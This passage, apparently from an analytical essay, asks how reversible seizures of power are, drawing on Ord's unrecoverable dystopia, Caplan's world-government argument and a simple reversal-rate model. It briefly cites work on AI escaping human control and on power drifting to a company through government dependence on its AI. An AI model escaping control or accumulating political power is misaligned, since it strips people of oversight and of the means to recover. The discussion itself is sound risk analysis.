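In the illustrative figures used earlier, the reversal rate in a coup's first week was at most about 36 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of ten days, the time Maersk took to reinstall its machines. The average wait is five years at the model's starting rate of 0.2 a year, and fifty years at the floor of 0.02, once the early remedies have gone. An attack that is at first almost as recoverable as a cyber intrusion can therefore become much harder to recover from than COVID-19 while the same people are still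 in charge.

The time since a seizure of power is only a rough guide to whether it can be reversed, because rulers dismantle remedies at different speeds. Some seizures have no clear start. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes an unintended one, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations and political power gradually moves to the company. It would be more useful to ask which remedies could still work than how much time has passed.

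According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a society with little resilience has to rely more on recovery, and that recovery is slower, costlier and less likely to succeed. The paper is about AI that escapes human control, and its priorities include food, medicines and electricity, but its reasoning also applies to politics. A country that protects its judges and keeps paper records of votes before an attack has more ways to reverse the damage, just as a company with offline backups has more ways to recover from a cyber intrusion.

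Foreign countries can help without sending troops. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans crossed it to reach West Germany, which treated them as citizens. Their departure embarrassed the East German government and encouraged protesters at home. The Berlin Wall opened two months later. Free rival countries also shelter exiles, publish what a regime censors and let its citizens see how other people live.

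Free rival countries make it more likely that entrenched rule will be reversed, but they don't guarantee it. North Korea's rulers have twice passed power from father to son, even though neighbouring South Korea is richer and freer. They did so partly by keeping most of their people from leaving or learning about the South, and they had help from China. It is still an open question what would happen if there were no free rivals.

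### Ord's unrecoverable dystopia

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts the permanent loss of a good future as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives. He lists three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation is intact "but locked into a terrible form". COVID-19 was far from an existential catastrophe. If a seizure of power could lead to an unrecoverable dystopia, the worst political attack would be worse than any pandemic from which humanity recovers.

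Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to an EA Forum summary, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. A seizure of power would most likely produce an enforced dystopia. North Korea is arguably a stable one on the scale of a single country, according to the same summary.

In a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord classifies a dystopia that ends by the prospects it leaves humanity. If humanity still has all its chances, he calls the period a "dark age", however bad it was. If humanity is left much more likely to collapse than to flourish, he counts the dystopia as an existential catastrophe. His category therefore differs from lock-in, since a dystopia need not last forever to qualify. A tyranny that fell after a thousand years might be a dark age, while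 one that ended in extinction after a century would be an existential catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a similarly demanding test for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must have lost its influence over the future and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this test as long as people can still replace the system or reverse the arrangement. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is also insufficient, because the loss of each means of recovery needs its own explanation. No historical seizure of power has come close to meeting the test, since every one has left other states outside its control.

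### Caplan's argument about world government

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 essay in a collection on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan explains why those other states might matter so much. As 80,000 Hours summarises it, past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign armies defeated them or because a successor relaxed control, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. Successors did so partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better.

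A regime could try to keep its future leaders from learning this. But in a summary at Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state must stay in contact with free countries to avoid falling dangerously behind them, and that this contact demoralises its future leaders. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, since it would have no rivals to keep up with and its future leaders would have nothing better to compare it with. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, adds that people could not escape a world government by moving abroad.

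Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, a figure he repeated at Econlib (2008). In the essay, he also put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how heavily his argument relies on the existence of free rival countries.

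80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan's 5% because most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. Part of this seeming disagreement arises because Caplan's estimate is for regimes that last a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours treats it as an estimate for regimes that never end, which anyone would expect to be rarer.

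In the reversal model, a regime that had already removed the early remedies would have about two chances in a billion of lasting a thousand years if the floor were 0.02 a year, and about a 14% chance if it were 0.002. Caplan's scenario therefore requires a regime far more secure than ordinary dictatorships, but not a perfectly secure one.

Caplan's account of succession has gaps. Khrushchev ended mass terror, but he didn't let Soviet citizens choose their government, and one-party rule lasted for decades after Stalin's death. Regimes usually survive a ruler's death, and Caplan's evidence comes from a handful of totalitarian states. His argument about rivals is more convincing because it doesn't depend on succession alone. Without foreign countries, a regime's opponents could also get no refuge, money or military help from abroad.

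Caplan's argument also affects how governments should weigh pandemics against political attacks. He fears that the threat of an engineered pandemic or another global danger could persuade states to unite and watch their citizens closely, and that they might become totalitarian in the process. A policy that made pandemics less likely could then make seizures of power harder to reverse. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a risk. It thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth it, but says it doesn't know exactly how to balance the two. It recommends finding forms of surveillance that respect privacy and allow public oversight. Testing sewage for new pathogens, for example, can warn a city of an outbreak without recording residents' movements.
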